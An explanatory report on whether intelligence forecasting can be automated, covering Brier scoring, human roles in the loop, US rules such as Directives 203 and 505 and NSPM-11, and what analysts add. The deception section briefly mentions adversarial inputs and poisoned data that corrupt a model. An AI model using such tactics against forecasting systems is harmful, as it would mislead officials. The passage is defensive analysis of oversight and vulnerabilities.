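# Human Analysts in Intelligence Forecasting and the Case for and against Full Automation

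## How intelligence forecasts are made and where a person can stand in the process

Intelligence forecasting predicts events such as whether a war will start, who will win an election, or how far an outbreak will spread. Governments want it because their officials cannot be present in most of the places that matter to them. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to collect information and work out what it means, hoping to reduce their uncertainty. In the United States this is the job of the intelligence community (IC), 18 organisations that include the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence arms of the armed forces. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them.

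Intelligence agencies have traditionally relied on human analysts to make forecasts. Statistical models and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can now estimate the probabilities of many of the same events, so agencies have to decide how much of the work still needs a person. That depends partly on the person's role, and the possible roles are easier to tell apart once it is clear how a forecast is made.

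### From a policymaker's need to a delivered judgement

An official in Washington who is planning a relief operation might want to know whether a ceasefire that came into force between two countries last month will last. *How the IC Works*, an official guide from the U.S. Intelligence Community, divides the work of answering such a question into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

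In the planning step, policymakers set priorities and the IC's coordinators talk with them about what they need to know. An official might ask whether a ceasefire will last, but that question is too loose to answer well. One night of shelling may or may not count as ending a ceasefire, and a government can renounce one without firing a shot. The analyst and the official might agree to ask instead whether either side will formally withdraw or launch a ground offensive before 1 April. This is a forecasting question because it concerns a future event and has a deadline and a stated rule for deciding the answer.

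Agencies then collect intercepted messages, satellite images, reports from human sources and local press reports. Most of this material is raw, meaning that nobody has yet examined it thoroughly, and specialists decode, translate and sort it. An analyst then assesses it. To judge whether a ceasefire will hold, she might start with how often comparable ceasefires have lasted for the period in question, then adjust that estimate for the details of this one: reserve units going home, a general who told a source that he expects to fight again in the spring, and the chance that the general wanted the remark passed on. Her assessment is reviewed and becomes finished intelligence for policymakers or commanders, who may ask further questions that start the cycle again.

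Review can take up much of the time, though the official list of six steps has no separate entry for it. It is most elaborate for a National Intelligence Estimate, the IC's most authoritative written assessment of a single issue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the procedure as of about 2008. The Director of National Intelligence authorises the request. A senior officer of the National Intelligence Council, which runs the process, circulates terms of reference and picks a lead drafter. Agency experts comment on the draft, agency representatives meet to argue over it, and the CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. The council reviews the final draft, and a board of senior officials approves it before delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* gives much the same account and notes that coordination can take a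 long time. The Council on Foreign Relations reports two to three weeks for a "fast track" estimate under the older practice, and seventeen months for the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. A daily briefing plainly passes through fewer hands before it reaches officials.

A judgement can pass many human reviewers and still be unsound. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons went through the process in under three weeks, and the Senate's intelligence committee later found that most of its main judgements overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. The committee blamed an assumption that analysts, collectors and managers all shared. Another reviewer who shares the assumption will not catch that kind of error. The process did preserve some dissent, such as a footnote in which the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear-weapons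 programme.

### An estimate and a tournament forecast

In finished intelligence, the answer about the ceasefire would probably read something like "the ceasefire is likely to hold through March", followed by the reasons, the quality of the sources, the plausible alternatives and the signs that would change the analyst's mind. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive that governs US analytic products, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The estimate may also state the analyst's confidence in the evidence and logic behind the judgement. This is separate from the probability, so an analyst can be highly confident that an event has only an even chance.

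Many analysts prefer to express likelihood in words. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that words work better than percentages in written products, and recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that would have made no difference to the reader. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the purpose of an estimate, which is to give an official something to reason with as well as a degree of belief.

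A forecasting tournament requires much less. Its organisers publish a list of questions, participants give a probability for each, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. GJ Open is a public site of this kind that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year research project on forecasting by crowds. Under the rules in GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the ceasefire question would close at a set date and time, and credible press reports would generally settle the answer. If the facts remained unclear, the site could consult outside experts or void the question. Participants may explain their reasoning, but the score depends only on the probability.

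A scoreable question may miss what the official cares about, and GJ Open acknowledges this tension. A narrow question about one well-defined scenario is easy to resolve, but the event that matters can happen in a way the question did not list. For military operations, the site therefore uses plain language and accepts that it will sometimes be unclear how a question should resolve. An example would be a ceasefire that both sides violate every week but neither abandons.

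### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle what makes a weather forecast good, a matter that meteorologists had by then disputed for more than half a century. For a yes-or-no question, let *f* be the forecast probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

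Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose the analyst gives the ceasefire a probability of 0.8. If it holds, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it collapses, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much. A forecaster who says 0.5 about everything scores 0.25 every time and needs to know nothing, so 0.25 is a natural mark to beat.

Studies compute the score in different ways. GJ Open adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. A forecast of 70 percent on an event that happens scores 0.09 by the formula above and 0.18 on GJ Open. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.5 on GJ Open instead of 0.25, and the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, uses the single-outcome formula for ForecastBench,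 a benchmark that scores AI systems and people on forecasting questions. An average of 0.3 is worse than always forecasting 50 percent under that formula but better under GJ Open's, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which formula each one used.

The Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome to reward honest forecasts. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that the score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If an analyst believes that the ceasefire has a 0.7 chance of holding and reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1.0, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If the score used the plain distance instead, reporting 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 would give 0.30, so she would do best to feign certainty.

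Verbal estimates are hard to score this way. "Likely" covers probabilities from 0.55 to 0.80, so if the ceasefire holds, the forecast's score could be anywhere from about 0.20 down to 0.04. Researchers who want to score finished intelligence have to pick a number for the analyst or ask her for one.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst gives each of ten ceasefires a 70 percent chance of holding and seven hold, she is well calibrated at that level; if only four hold, she was overconfident. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, because even a well-calibrated analyst should see three in ten ceasefires collapse after a 70 percent forecast. Judging a forecaster, human or machine, therefore takes a long run of resolved questions.

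Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. If five of ten ceasefires hold, a forecaster who says 0.5 for all ten is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who says 0.8 for five of them, of which four hold, and 0.2 for the other five, of which one holds. The first scores 0.25 and the second a better 0.16, because the second could tell the sturdier ceasefires from the weaker ones, which is the information the official wanted.

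Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. A forecaster who answers only easy questions will score very well. To account for this, GJ Open compares each participant's score with the median score on the same question over the same days, and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty. If analysts and a machine answered different sets of questions, we can't tell which is better by comparing their raw Brier scores.

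### Four positions for the human

A person can stand in any of four positions between the question and the reader.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author who uses a tool | Makes the judgement, with software that searches, drafts or checks | No forecast exists |
| Contributor | Gives a probability, which a rule combines with a machine's | The rule may still produce a forecast from what remains |
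| Reviewer | Approves, changes or blocks each machine forecast | The forecast stays unpublished |
| Supervisor | Watches scores, audits and samples, and can correct or stop the system | Forecasts keep going out |

The CIA's public plans mostly keep analysts as authors and give them better tools. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI assistants to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends while people continue to make the important decisions. Human contributors were central to the *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, a programme run by IARPA, the IC's research agency, that ended in 2020. It built systems for hybrid forecasting, which combines human judgements and machine forecasts into one probability. If the analyst's forecast for the ceasefire is 0.8, the model's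 is 0.6 and the aggregation rule is a simple average, the reader gets 0.7.

A reviewer checks each forecast and can override the machine's number, meaning replace or adjust it. A supervisor oversees the system as a whole and does not intervene in individual forecasts. In fully automated forecasting, no person makes, adjusts or approves the individual forecast, so there can be a supervisor but nobody in the other three positions.

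People use the phrase "human in the loop" for authors, contributors and reviewers alike. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) gives the common definition as a process that integrates human knowledge and experience into, for example, a machine-learning model, which makes the human close to a contributor. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses the phrase for a system that takes no action without a human's approval, which makes the human a reviewer; a person who supervises a system that acts by itself is "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) applies "in the loop" to a judge who consults a risk score and then decides the case, which makes the judge an author who uses a tool.

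Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial image with a test of whether the process would still produce a forecast if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if their contribution is necessary, and a switch if they can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become, while a short window in which someone may veto is a switch. The test classifies authors, reviewers and supervisors clearly, but contributors are harder to place. A system that averages forecasts from fifty people and a model is barely affected when one person is absent, whereas the same system with a single analyst may be designed to wait for that analyst's forecast.

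The timing of the supervisor's review also matters. If the ceasefire forecast reaches the official on Monday and the audit is on Friday, the audit can improve next week's forecasts but comes too late to correct Monday's. If the agency holds each batch until someone has had a chance to look at it, that person can still stop a bad forecast.

Requiring a person to approve every output does not necessarily provide useful oversight. Baum and Laux observe that someone who clicks "approve" each time without exercising judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing, and they think a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues against using the phrase "in the loop" at all for deployed decision systems, because it lets a vendor or an agency suggest safety without saying who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene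 and whether intervening changes anything. It is sensible to ask the same questions about an intelligence forecast, since they remain open when a report says only that an analyst is in the loop.

Recent announcements about automated intelligence products can leave the human role unclear. In June 2025 Breaking Defense quoted the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, saying that "no human hands" took part in disseminating certain products labelled as machine-generated. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a document that AI wrote without human involvement. A person may still have reviewed a report that no human wrote, and full automation differs from per-forecast review in having no such reviewer. Neither case is known to have involved a forecast.

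The arguments for keeping a person depend on the person's position in the process. The case for a human author rests on expertise, access to sources and the ability to explain a judgement to the official who has to use it. The case for a contributor is mostly an empirical question of whether adding the human forecast lowers the Brier score. The case for a reviewer depends on whether overrides correct more errors than they introduce, and whether automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has made approval a formality. A supervisor's value depends on whether scores and audits reveal a failing system before it has misled many readers. Evidence about one position is therefore of little use in judging another. For example, a crowd of people may improve a model's average accuracy even if one tired reviewer would not.

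It also matters when the person sees the model's forecast. A contributor who commits to a forecast of 0.8 before seeing the model's adds something the model did not have, while a reviewer who starts from the model's 0.6 may reason her way back to that number. Baum and Laux note that long exposure to a predictive model also shapes an analyst's own intuitions, so her agreement with the model becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

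### A forecast is not a decision

According to the official guide, finished intelligence goes to leaders, who then make the decisions, and ODNI likewise describes its purpose as informing them. The same forecast can justify different decisions. Suppose the ceasefire has a 0.7 chance of holding and a 0.3 chance of collapsing. Withdrawing relief staff now would cost 2 million dollars, and having them caught in renewed fighting would cost 20 million. Staying carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 million, so on these figures the official should withdraw them, even though the ceasefire will probably hold. Another official is deciding whether to reopen a trade office that would gain a certain amount if the ceasefire held and lose the same amount if it collapsed. On the same forecast, that official should reopen it. Both decisions use the same probability, but the officials have different costs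 to weigh and must judge for themselves which ones matter.

Debates about aircraft or weapons therefore apply only partly to forecasting, because the human in the loop there approves an action, whereas a reviewer of forecasts approves the release of a judgement and an official still has to decide what to do about it. The official's decision is a safeguard, but a weak one if the official simply follows the forecast instead of weighing it against other considerations. A similar problem has arisen in credit scoring, where, as Baum and Laux recount, the EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision. An intelligence forecast would come close to being one if an agency set a probability at which an evacuation order went out automatically.

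## What US rules require of a human analyst

The main public rules on US intelligence analysis make people accountable for analysis, and one of them gives staff the power to reject an AI system's output. None requires a person to approve each forecast before release. Agencies usually do more in practice than these rules require.

The rules differ in how binding they are. Only Congress can change a statute. The Director of National Intelligence issues and can amend Intelligence Community Directives, which apply to the whole IC. Presidents issue national security memoranda, which their successors can cancel. Much of the editing and coordination that a product goes through is custom, although internal rules that the public cannot see may require some of it.

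### The 2004 act and the Iraq estimate

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence. Congress passed the act three years after the September 11 attacks and five months after the Senate's intelligence committee published its findings on the 2002 Iraq weapons estimate. The act requires the Director to make an individual or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft. That individual or office must regularly review products and check, among other things, whether they describe their sources properly, express uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions. The Iraq estimate had failed to make that separation and presented a shared assumption as a finding.

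The act makes someone accountable for the standard of analysis across the intelligence community. It does not require a named person to sign each product or a human to write it, presumably because hardly anyone in Congress in 2004 was thinking about machine authors.

Congress addressed AI in a later statute, a section of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2023. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, the section requires the Director to write and maintain rules on how the IC buys, builds, uses and maintains AI, in line with ODNI's AI ethics guidance. The part of the text that CustomsMobile reproduces covers matters such as minimum documentation for synthetic training data and the use of models trained by third parties. This evidence suggests that Congress left the analyst's role to the Director. But Congress usually passes a new authorization act each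 year, and the acts for fiscal years 2025 to 2027 may go further.

### Directive 203 and its standards

Directive 203 turns the 2004 act into working rules. ODNI first issued it in 2007, replaced it in 2015 and has amended it since. Its five analytic standards follow the act almost word for word: analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. Those nine require an analytic product to

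1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgements;
3. separate the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. be relevant to the customer and address the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
7. explain whether its judgements have changed since earlier products;
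8. make accurate judgements, including difficult ones that might turn out wrong;
9. use visual information where it helps.

Several of these standards apply directly to forecasts. In the ceasefire example, under the first standard, the analyst would tell the official that the warning about spring fighting comes from one source's conversation with a general, who may have wanted it passed on. (A companion, Directive 206, governs how she describes that source.) Under the fourth, she would explain how the ceasefire might fail and what signs would suggest that failure was becoming more likely. ODNI says that considering alternatives is particularly important when a judgment involves complexity, and gives forecasting future trends as an example. Under the seventh, she would explain why she said "very likely" last month and only "likely" now.

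The second standard comes with a scale. A product that expresses likelihood must take its words from one of two sets.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
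| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets of terms, and a product that does so must carry a disclaimer. The bands vary in width, so a forecast that climbs from 57 to 78 percent stays "likely", while a move from 79 to 81 percent changes the term. The scale has no term for 0 or 100 percent. It also has no provision for using a number without a term. On a literal reading, a product that gives the ceasefire a 62 percent chance also has to include the word "likely" or "probable".

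An intelligence product also must not put a degree of likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which describes the analyst's confidence in the basis for her judgement. "We have high confidence that the ceasefire is likely to hold" breaks this rule. A hurried reader could take "high confidence" to mean a high probability. The analyst can instead write "The ceasefire is likely to hold. We have high confidence in this judgement", and then give her reasons.

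ODNI wrote all of this about human analysts. They must be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and as part of accuracy, they must make sure the customer receives the message they intended. That wording is a poor fit for a forecast that no analyst wrote. However, the directive does not explicitly require a human author, and it does not require anyone to sign off on a product before release.

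The head of each agency must ensure that products apply the standards, run a programme that evaluates them, and have analysts trained every year. ODNI conducts periodic reviews across the IC, choosing subjects or regions each year, and prepares the findings for Congress. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can go to an official in their own agency and then to an independent ombuds at ODNI. Evaluators can find a bad forecast through these evaluations and reviews, but often only after an official has read it.

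The standards are also flexible. Agencies adapt them to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, and most of the detailed guidance uses "should", while the likelihood scale uses "must". An agency could reasonably argue that a nightly list of probabilities needs less explanation than a National Intelligence Estimate, but it would be harder to argue that the list needs no explanation.

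### Directive 505 and the power to reject

The rule that deals with AI directly is ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect orders that President Trump had signed on his first day in office, several of them on diversity and gender. The amended text keeps a section, D.6, on the place of people in the work:

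- IC personnel remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that derive from insights they gain with AI.
- They must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with, and they answer for keeping to it.
- They must be able to review and challenge AI findings, and to reject or replace them "when appropriate".
- Recipients must learn, for instance from a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. An agency may omit the notice where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it.

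The third requirement comes closest to a rule that keeps a person in the loop, but it requires only that staff be able to reject a finding. D.6 does not oblige them to examine every finding, and "when appropriate" lets the agency decide when they should. In Baum and Laux's terms, the section requires a switch rather than a gate, meaning that a person can intervene but the process may run without them. The directive also refers to "IC personnel" in general, so the person who is accountable for a forecast could be the analyst who used it, her manager, or the official who runs the system.

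Directive 505 does require each agency to have a process for approving a given AI system for a given use. The agency must then test the system for unexpected shifts in performance, audit it periodically, register it in a central inventory, and establish who is accountable when it produces something inaccurate. Under these rules, an agency would have to approve the ceasefire model before using it and keep checking it afterwards, but it would not have to approve individual outputs, such as the 0.6 that the model produced on Monday.

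D.7.c connects the directive to the older standards by requiring agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that personnel can adhere to Directives 203 and 206. People therefore remain responsible for meeting the standards. For a forecasting model, this requirement could matter more than D.6. If the model gives a probability but cannot show which reports affected it, an analyst who passes the number on cannot describe her sources properly, even if she has the power to reject it. The directive also requires agencies to keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable.

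Only the risk-management part of Directive 505 applies to a tool that anyone can use free of charge, if the agency uses it lawfully, on the public's terms and without modification. The directive also exempts tests for a purchasing decision, as long as the agency does not use the system in its operations. An analyst who consulted a free public chatbot about the ceasefire would still have to follow all of Directive 203, but D.6 would not apply.

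Under D.5.b, the risk-management part, an agency may waive one of the minimum practices in the IC's risk framework if it reports the waiver to the IC's Chief AI Officer within three days. This power covers the practices that Directive 505 took from a White House framework, one of which concerned human oversight. It does not extend to D.6, so an agency cannot use it to cancel the duty of accountability or the ability to reject a finding.

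### The 2024 framework was a labelling rule

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security, with a framework of detailed rules. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the framework. The framework prohibits producing and disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs "without sufficient warnings" that would let the reader recognise it as such. An agency that labelled its AI-only forecast clearly enough therefore did not breach this prohibition.

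The framework's list also barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Since the drafters required a person there, requiring only a label for intelligence analysis was probably not an oversight. The nuclear rule could still have covered some forecasts, since a warning that another state is about to launch missiles might well count as an action critical to informing such a decision.

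AI-only analysis did face other conditions. The framework presumed a use of AI to be "high-impact" if AI was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence, and high-impact uses triggered a set of minimum practices. Before using such a system, an agency had to

- assess its risks and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives did;
- test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have independent reviewers evaluate it;
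- train its operators and put in place processes against automation bias;
- ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions or actions based on AI, with clear human accountability.

This last practice mattered most for a fully automated forecast, but the words "and/or" and "appropriate" gave agencies wide latitude in how to follow it. Having a person read every forecast would have satisfied it, and so might having a supervisor who watched the scores and could escalate a problem. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the practice for up to a year at a time, after determining in writing that compliance would increase certain risks, unacceptably impede critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Agency leaders had to be told of the waiver immediately, and the president's national security adviser within three days.

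### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was almost certainly rescinded too, since it existed to fulfil a section of that memorandum, though a month later it was still listed on the IC's public page for its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. The White House replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to adopt AI faster and contains no counterpart to the labelling rule or to the presumption about finished intelligence.

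The memorandum assigns accountability to senior officials. Commanders, directors and heads of agencies remain responsible for ensuring that the use of AI respects free speech, privacy and civil liberties and avoids ideological bias. Those obligations have little to do with the quality of a forecast about a foreign ceasefire. The memorandum also has a more relevant requirement, that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed, which is much closer to a supervisor's job than a reviewer's.

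Commentators disagree about how much the change matters. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said that it had burdened the adoption of AI with ideological mandates. Two former officials now at the Council on Foreign Relations found less of a break. They wrote separate sections of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and both regard accountability as a central part of the new policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the policy requires speed and safeguards together and puts responsibility where authority already lies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change on policy, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

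The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, takes the opposite view, though Horowitz may be right about the principles and EPIC about the working rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the old framework prohibited certain uses, identified others that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices, and that NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable. EPIC is concerned with civil liberties, but its point also applies to forecasting, because a general commitment to accountability does not establish whether an agency may send out an AI-only assessment, or with what warning.

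The size of the gap depends on documents that are not public or not finished. NSPM-11 set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September 2026, for a new policy on the governance of AI in national security systems and for a classified annex. President Trump ordered officials to re-establish one of the two bodies responsible for the policy, the Committee on National Security Systems, only a week after he signed NSPM-11, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early October. The policy may be late, or the government may have issued it without publishing it.

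The status of Directive 505 is also unclear, but the better reading is that it survived. It rests on statutes and a much older executive order, and NSPM-11 orders agency heads to update their policies once the new guidance arrives, which would be odd if those policies had already lapsed. The argument against this reading is that ODNI wrote the directive partly to advance NSM-25, so it could count as "associated guidance". ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 505 in late July 2026, beside a notice that IC policies were under review, but this is weak evidence because the archived site warned that it was no longer updated. No revised version seems to be public. One may appear under another name, since *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports that an executive order of 29 September has federal agencies write "super intelligence"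 in place of "artificial intelligence".

If the directive does survive, the rescission affected some of its provisions more than others. Those on impact assessments and minimum risk practices refer to NSM-25 and the framework, both now cancelled. D.6, which requires telling recipients about AI-produced data, refers to neither, so it would still apply even though the White House version of that duty is gone.

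The Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence elements, offered an early example of how an agency might rewrite its rules when it revised its AI directive in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the previous version required human oversight wherever AI served a significant or final agency decision, or affected safety or rights. The new version requires it for high-impact uses, where the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The department took that test from civilian guidance, and NSPM-11 calls for the new national security policy to resemble the same guidance as far as appropriate. Under such a test, a ceasefire forecast that automatically triggered an evacuation would probably need human oversight, but one that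 an official weighed against other reports probably would not.

The revised directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions, where law and government-wide policy allow. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

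### Approval of each forecast, or someone who answers for it

Suppose an agency's model produces 400 forecasts every night, labels them as AI-written, and sends them to officials. A branch chief is accountable for the system. Analysts can withdraw or replace any forecast, but on most days they open only a few. Whether this complies with the rules depends mainly on how one reads D.6.

On a strict reading, the agency has to hold each forecast until somebody has at least had a chance to look at it. AI "must enable and enhance the decisions of IC personnel", and nobody in the IC has decided anything about a forecast that no one opened. The power to reject a finding is also much less useful once an official has acted on it.

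The looser reading has more support in the texts. ODNI wrote that staff must be "able" to reject findings, and it required approval of systems and uses but not of outputs. It signed Directive 505 less than three months after the 2024 framework set conditions for AI-only finished intelligence, and it made those conditions part of the directive's risk rules. If ODNI had meant to forbid what the framework allowed, it would surely have said so. The CIA does not seem to treat the rules as a ban either, since it has reportedly produced an intelligence report that no human wrote.

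On this reading, the public texts require an accountable person and the power to reject forecasts in practice, but not approval of each forecast. A classified annex or an agency's internal rules could demand more, and custom already does. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes planned AI coworkers at the CIA that would help with drafting and triage while analysts review the results. The Intelligence Community's published ethics principles also favour tempering technological guidance with human judgement, especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights, but they are guidance and do not require sign-off.

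The branch chief's arrangement therefore probably complies, provided that the forecasts meet Directive 203 and the analysts can withdraw them in practice. Neither directive specifies how quickly analysts must be able to withdraw a forecast or how many forecasts one person may be responsible for.

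## What analysts contribute beyond a probability

The rules hold people accountable for analysis but do not require anyone to approve each forecast, so the case for keeping analysts depends largely on what they do besides estimating probabilities. Martin's account of intelligence as delegation helps classify those tasks. In his terms, decision-makers delegate both their senses and their sense-making, and they want an advantage over competitors as well as less uncertainty.

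That definition does not require the delegate to be a person. Some reasons for keeping a human analyst depend on the present limits of machines. Analysts may be better at judging poor sources, detecting deception and noticing that a situation has no useful precedent, but these reasons would no longer hold if machines became better at those tasks. Other reasons come from the delegation itself. Somebody has to find out what the official needs to know and answer follow-up questions. A more accurate machine would not remove these needs, though it might change who meets them.

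Two think-tank studies make the case for analysts. *The Analytic Edge* (2020), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that technology is most useful for establishing what is happening, while human experts explain why and what it implies for US interests. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) is based on workshops that the US-based Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) ran with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Participants agreed that generative AI would not replace analysts for now, because it lacked their "expert intuition" for connecting scattered pieces of information and explaining what they meant. Both studies drew on discussions among experts, and neither tested how well analysts do these things.

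The CIA's current position is similar but less clear. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, 2026). He also said that it would help draft their key judgements, though drafting judgements is hard to separate from thinking. Within a decade, he said, the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

### Judging secret, sparse and contradictory sources

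Officials rarely need an intelligence service to answer questions that good public data can settle. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that the information on any issue worth analysing is incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory, whereas generative AI works best with ample, reliable data.

The ceasefire example shows why judging sources matters to a forecast. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30 percent chance of collapse, and an agency reports that a general expects to fight again in the spring. She thinks such a report is twice as likely if a collapse is coming as if it is not. The odds of collapse double from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46 percent. A second agency then reports the same thing. If its source is independent, the odds double again to 12:7, or 63 percent. If both reports trace back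 to one dinner conversation, the second adds nothing and the forecast should stay at 46 percent. Any computer can do this arithmetic, but it is difficult to discover that the two reports have the same origin, particularly when each agency has disguised its source to protect it.

Analysts have made serious mistakes at this task. The 2002 Iraq estimate relied on an informant code-named Curveball for many of its claims about mobile biological-weapons laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, the American analysts who used his reports had not questioned him, and he later admitted inventing the story. CSIS warns that analysts who trust a small set of highly classified sources tend to miss or discount reports that contradict those sources, and suggests that AI could bring such reports to their attention. Participants in SCSP's workshops thought that language models might cherry-pick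 less than analysts when weighing large amounts of material.

Access to secrets, sometimes cited in defense of human analysts, is a weak reason to keep them, because a machine with permission to use a classified network can also read the spies' reports stored there. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) argues that technology is good at monitoring what adversaries do, but that only human sources can reliably reveal what they intend. That is a reason to keep recruiting spies, rather than a reason to keep analysts. CSIS identified incompatible systems and security barriers as obstacles to combining secret and public data, but an agency could solve these engineering and policy problems.

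A better reason for caution is that automation might weaken the skill agencies hope to keep. Former analysts and others close to the work told SCSP that reading incoming reports is partly how analysts become experts. If software removes everything except the most relevant items, analysts lose the marginal material that teaches them how a country works and occasionally reveals an overlooked connection. An agency's analysts could be good judges of sources when it introduces the system and worse ones ten years later.

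### Detecting deception

An adversary can deceive a human analyst by controlling the evidence she sees. It can turn an informant, stage activity where a satellite will photograph it, or hold a misleading conversation on a line it knows is tapped. False evidence works best when it confirms what the analyst already expects. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to convince German intelligence that the main invasion of France would come near Calais. The Germans already thought Calais was the most likely landing site, and they kept forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings.

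A system that reads open sources is vulnerable in other ways. An adversary can spread a false story across many outlets and accounts, so that repetition looks like independent confirmation, or it can forge images and recordings. CSIS also warns of material designed to make an algorithm misclassify its input, and of "poisoned" data that corrupts a model. A lie that fools one analyst might affect her reports and those of colleagues who rely on her, while a weakness in a widely used model could affect forecasts on many subjects at once.

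Both analysts and machines can be misled, whether their sources are public or secret. Analysts read the same newspapers as the machine, increasingly through a machine's summary, and a machine with access to secret reporting will take in an informant's lies along with the truth. An adversary can also do harm without deceiving anyone about events. CSIS points out that analysts could abandon a working AI system if they were persuaded that it had been compromised.

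It is hard to establish whether human analysts or machines are better at detecting deception. Human judgement supposedly matters most here, because an analyst can ask who wanted her to see a piece of evidence and why. If she decides that someone planted the general's remark, she should stay near her original 30 percent. But a language model can consider the same question, and software may be better at spotting that 200 accounts posted a story within a minute of each other. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from past cases, because agencies don't know about the deceptions they never discovered.

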